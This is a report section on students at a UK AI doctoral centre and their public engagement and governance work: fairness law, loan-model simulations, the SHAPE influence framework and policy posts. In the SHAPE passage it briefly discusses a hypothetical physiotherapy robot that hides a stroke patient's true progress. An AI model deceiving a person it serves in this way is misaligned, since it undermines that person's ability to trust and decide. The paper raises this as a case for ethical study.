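Anna Gausen's Accessible AI explains AI to non-specialists through Instagram posts, reports and talks. It was running by 2021, when Gausen entered it for a design award, according to The Index Project's *Accessible AI* (2021). She works on it with a creative researcher. She told STAI CDT (2024) that AI affects everyone "yet people feel like they need a PhD to engage with it".

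One of the project's reports, on colonialism and AI, argues that AI could repeat colonial patterns by exploiting workers and testing unfinished products on marginalised groups. Another student, Luke Thorburn, co-wrote *Understanding Recommenders*, a blog about the algorithms that choose what people see online. Both projects can reach people outside universities, but the centre has not published audience figures for either.

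### What demonstrations can do

Most of this work falls short of RRI's standard, because nothing that visitors said was likely to change the research. But that would be a harsh standard for a student's afternoon at a festival. Consultations tend to attract people who already have an opinion and some spare time, whereas a family at a festival can just walk up to a robot. Almost 60% of the more than 1,500 people at the 2024 festival had no previous connection with King's, according to King's College London's *Return of five-day Festival of AI sees over 1500 people exploring AI* (2024), although people who go to an AI festival are probably more interested in AI than most.

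People also need to know something about a technology before they can say much about how researchers should design it, and the picture generator group's experience suggests that many lack this knowledge. Students need practice explaining their work, because a nurse who doesn't understand a student's explanation of a planner can't give useful advice about it. Adalat told STAI CDT that researchers get used to jargon because they mostly talk to colleagues who understand it.

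There is little evidence for these benefits. King's has published attendance figures and favourable comments from its festivals, but neither King's nor the centre has published an evaluation of what people learned at the students' stalls. *King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence delivers 2025 Festival to over 3,600 attendees* (2025), King's account of that year's festival, does not mention any of the centre's students.

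Some students have instead asked for people's views as part of their research. STAI CDT reports that Muhammad Malik studied what farm workers think about fruit-picking robots, which companies often design around technical and business priorities. Another project looked at women's privacy concerns when they ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Both projects are closer to what RRI means by engagement than most of the festival stalls are, although the centre presents them as research and not as public engagement.

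## What work have students done on AI governance?

Students have contributed to AI governance mostly through research. Their most substantial work is on how discrimination law applies to technical methods for making AI fairer, and how such methods affect the finances of the people they are meant to help. Others have written about manipulation and power, and a few have taken posts in or close to government. About one in six of the students who appear in the centre's news has done work of this kind. Outside experts often supplied the legal and policy knowledge, and there is no public sign that a government or company has changed anything because of the students' work.

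### Fairness and discrimination law

Madeleine Waller, who joined the centre in 2021, studies bias mitigation methods, which aim to reduce discrimination in AI systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people. These methods can change the data a system learns from, how it learns, or the answers it produces. Waller first surveyed them with two King's academics in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023).

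The same team then asked whether anyone could use the methods lawfully. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) compared existing methods with the law, without running experiments, and listed eight things that designers of new methods should consider, four practical and four legal. A longer article, *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024), extended the list to ten and added a checklist and a recruitment example.

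In the example, 10 men and 10 women apply for a job and a company has six interviews to offer. Its system picks four men and two women. The women's selection rate is 50% of the men's, below the 80% that US regulators treat as acceptable. A bias mitigation method then changes the result to three men and three women, which makes the two rates equal.

The method solves the problem by that measure, but it does so by taking an interview from one man and giving it to one woman because of their sex. Waller and colleagues call this positive discrimination, which UK law forbids except as "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group. The Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified rival, but not as a general policy, so an automatic rule would probably be unlawful. The company can't compromise either, because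 moving just one of the six interviews changes the split from four men and two women to three of each.

The company could instead hide the candidates' sex from the system, but the system might still mark people down for something associated with sex, such as a career break. To find out, the company would need to know each candidate's sex, and data protection law requires it to justify collecting that information. Most of the methods are useless without this information, but many companies never collect it, partly because they misunderstand the rules.

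Waller and colleagues suggest developing methods that explain a system's decisions, so that people can judge whether the reasons are fair. If an explanation showed that women were losing interviews because of career breaks, the company could decide that breaks were irrelevant to the job and ignore them for everyone. This might produce a third female interviewee without any rule about sex. An explanation would also help a rejected candidate, who has to present evidence of discrimination before the employer must justify itself. However, courts have decided few cases about such systems, so nobody can be very confident about what they would accept.

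The article misstates "equal opportunity", a common fairness measure. It compares the shares of selected men and selected women who were fit for the job, whereas the standard measure compares the shares of fit men and fit women who got an interview. The error doesn't affect the recruitment example, but it is awkward in advice about choosing measures.

Some of the legal knowledge came from outside the centre, which had no law course on record. Waller and her co-authors thank Karen Yeung, Paul Waller and a research group on law and digital society at the University of Birmingham for feedback on the legal aspects.

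### When a fairer model does harm

Mackenzie Jorgensen, who joined in 2020 and has since graduated, tested whether bias mitigation helps the people it is meant to help. *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100,000 loan applicants using American credit data from 2003. The models' only inputs were each applicant's race and credit score. Of the applicants, 12% were Black and the rest were White, and about 34% of the Black applicants would repay a loan.

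The models predicted who would repay, and the bank lent to everyone they approved. Borrowers who repaid gained 75 points on their credit score, and those who defaulted lost 150. The researchers took these figures from earlier work by Lydia Liu and colleagues. They trained four types of model, first without a fairness rule and then with each of five rules.

One model, a decision tree, sorted applicants through a series of simple tests. Without a fairness rule, its approval rates for the two groups differed by 49.40 percentage points. Demographic parity, a rule that requires equal approval rates, cut the gap to 0.45 points, while accuracy fell only from 88.18% to 84.66%. However, the Black applicants' credit scores now fell on average, whereas they had risen under the original model.

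For example, suppose 34 of 100 Black applicants would repay. The original model approves 20 of the 100, compared with 70 of every 100 White applicants, and the fairness rule raises the Black approval rate to 70% as well. The approval figures are invented, but the gap is close to the one in the experiment.

| For 100 Black applicants | Original model | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 20 | 70 |
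| Repayments | 17 | 34 at most |
| Defaults | 3 | 36 at least |
| Average change in credit score | +8.25 | −28.5 at best |

Even if the second model finds every applicant who would repay, it has to approve 36 who won't. It could also equalise the rates by approving fewer White applicants, but they make up 88% of the population, so changing their decisions would usually reduce accuracy more. In the experiment, the White applicants' average gain hardly changed.

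Four of the five rules left Black applicants worse off than no rule. The fifth, which equalises the models' overall error rates, made little difference to them. The researchers also created eight datasets with different proportions of Black applicants and of Black applicants who would repay. Training on more balanced data mostly didn't help when they tested the models on the original population.

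The results depend on how much a borrower loses by defaulting. If repaying gains a borrower 75 points and defaulting loses 150, a loan helps on average only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore tried other values. When they set the average gain and loss both at 100 points, only the rule requiring equal approval rates produced an average loss for Black applicants, although three other rules still did worse than no rule.

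A more serious objection is that the calculation ignores the harm of being refused a loan. In the example above, the original model turns down 17 people who would have repaid. Their scores stay the same, but they might lose a home or a business. Equal approval rates would be the better choice in the example only if each of those refusals did as much damage as losing about 216 points, or nearly one and a half defaults. That is a lot of damage, but a credit score is a poor measure of what a loan is worth to someone.

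Jorgensen and colleagues recommend that lenders test how a model's decisions affect people before using it, and design fairness rules around those effects. Their data had only two features, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real fairness rules backfire, though it is good evidence that they can.

The two students' findings could both apply to a British bank that imposed equal approval rates. The bank might push some Black borrowers into default and, if it changed individual decisions because of race, might also break the law. Jorgensen and Waller examined the legal question with their supervisors in *Investigating the Legality of Bias Mitigation Methods in the United Kingdom* (2023). One of their examples was a 2021 legal claim by Uber drivers who said they had unfairly lost their work because of automated facial recognition.

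The question matters more in the UK because the government has mostly relied on existing laws and regulators to govern AI. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) call for an updated legal framework on discrimination, among other changes. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, so the students were working on a problem that policy specialists also consider unsolved.

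### Influence and power

Three other students from the 2021 intake asked when it is wrong for an algorithm to influence someone. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, define influence as any action by one agent that causes a change in another. Since that includes every conversation, they assume that influence is acceptable unless something makes it wrong. Their framework lists five kinds of reason why it might be:

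- **Secrecy:** the person doesn't know that someone is trying to influence them, or how.
- **Harm:** the influence injures them or treats them unfairly.
- **Agency:** it removes options, bypasses their reasoning or is too hard to resist.
- **Privacy:** it depends on misused personal information or mass surveillance.
- **Exogeneity:** it puts someone else's interests ahead of theirs, or gives one group power over another.

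The framework can separate objections that people easily confuse. For example, the user of a social media feed may know that the company wants to keep them scrolling, but not that the feed does so by recommending posts increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. The objection here is that the company kept its method secret, even though it was open about its aim. If the feed also infers the user's mental health and uses this to choose posts, that raises a separate objection about privacy, which the company could address without fixing the first problem.

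The SHAPE framework's main weakness is that it gives no way to weigh one reason against another. In one of the paper's examples, a physiotherapy robot hides a stroke patient's true progress because this may help the patient recover. SHAPE helps a designer notice the conflict between the robot's secrecy and the possible benefit to the patient, but not resolve it. The paper acknowledges that the framework's categories overlap and that it does not draw firm lines between ethical and unethical influence.

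They also discuss three ways to put such principles into practice: professional norms, as in journalism; ethics reviews, as in research on people; and regulation, as in advertising. The draft EU AI Act they quote was much narrower than their framework. It would have banned manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and were likely to cause significant harm, so the robot would probably have been legal. SHAPE therefore seems more useful as a set of questions for designers than as a model for legislation, though there is no sign that any company has adopted it.

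According to STAI CDT, Luke Thorburn also presented a working paper on "bridging systems" in January 2023, written with Aviv Ovadya, a collaborator at Harvard. A bridging system is designed to increase understanding and trust between groups that disagree. Suppose one post gets 90 likes from the political left and 10 from the right, while another gets 40 from each. A feed that ranks posts by total likes puts the first on top, 100 to 80. A simple bridging feed could rank each post by its likes from the side that liked it less, which would put the second on top, 40 to 10.

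Agreement across groups isn't the same as truth or importance. A minority's complaint about discrimination may get little support from the majority because the majority is at fault, and a bridging feed could bury it. Someone also has to decide which divisions the feed should bridge, and that gives them power.

Jorgensen co-wrote a paper on that subject, "'Frontier AI,' Power, and the Public Interest", which the *Harvard Data Science Review* accepted in 2024. Its subtitle concerns who benefits and who decides. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues had written that the designers of any algorithmic system arguably have power over the societies that use it, and had pointed to citizens' assemblies as one way to give the public some control. Such an assembly would still need a company or government willing to act on its conclusions.

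These papers date from 2023 and 2024. The centre's later news about the students who wrote them mostly covers other topics, such as the tutorials on computational argumentation that Bezou-Vrakatseli and Waller gave at AI conferences. Jorgensen, however, continued working on the subject and finished a thesis called *Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI*.

### Work with policy bodies

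Jorgensen had the most direct experience of government while still a student, spending six months as an intern at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the government set up in 2018 to promote responsible uses of AI in the public and private sectors. Any effect the students had on the CDEI is harder to trace than its effect on their research. Waller's 2024 article draws on two CDEI reports, including one from 2023 about getting access to demographic data, and acknowledges Jorgensen's contribution to early discussions.

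Anna Gausen, from the 2020 intake, co-wrote *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a report assessing risks to safety and security, for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. She had gained relevant technical knowledge by using simulations to study how social media algorithms affect the spread of misinformation. The Turing centre gave her a route to policymakers that a computing department could not easily have provided.

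Two more recent posts are career steps with no recorded policy results yet. Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student, won a place in the spring 2025 group of the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European policy. Richard Willis, from the 2020 intake, was due to begin a postdoctoral job in June 2025 on a project about cooperative behaviour in AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute funds the project, so government may well read the results, although his job is research rather than policymaking.

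In February 2025 Waller hosted a talk at King's by Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, and asked him questions before the audience did. About 40 people came, according to STAI CDT's *Madeleine Waller hosts event with Lord Clement-Jones about Regulating AI* (2025). The university's Liberal Democrats organised the event, and the topics included their party's role in AI policy.

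Clement-Jones called for more regulation and rejected the idea that it holds back innovation. Ritchie and colleagues recount that his committee had judged existing regulation sufficient in 2018. Clement-Jones also discussed his bill on automated decisions by public authorities, a subject close to Waller's research. Students had a chance to question him, but there is no sign that Waller's findings influenced the bill.

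The centre's members also commented on the AI Safety Summit that the government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The centre published four of the comments on its website, one each from three members of staff and a student, Lennart Wachowiak. These focused on regulation, safety and trust, and the need to hear from a wider range of people, especially under-represented groups. The centre posted a fuller set on X.

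### How many students worked on governance

The headlines and summaries in STAI CDT's news archive from 2020 to summer 2026 name 48 students. Eight (17%) are mentioned in connection with research on law, influence or power, or a policy role: Waller, Jorgensen, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner, Thorburn, Gausen, Willis and Mason-Williams. Including Wachowiak for his summit comment and Matt Barker for chairing the policy session in Bath would raise the share to 21%.

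The true share could be lower, because the archive over-represents students with something to announce. The seven cohort members, excluding Mason-Williams, who was an aligned student, make up 11% of the 65 students the centre planned to admit. The true share could also be higher if some students worked on governance without getting into the news. Governance was a sideline for some of the eight, such as Brückner, whose other papers are about verifying neural networks.

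All seven cohort members joined in 2020 or 2021. None of the 34 students who started in 2022 and 2023 is among them, although the 2022 intake had been at the centre for almost four years by summer 2026. Governance work seems to have depended on the interests of a few students, and it did not grow with the centre.
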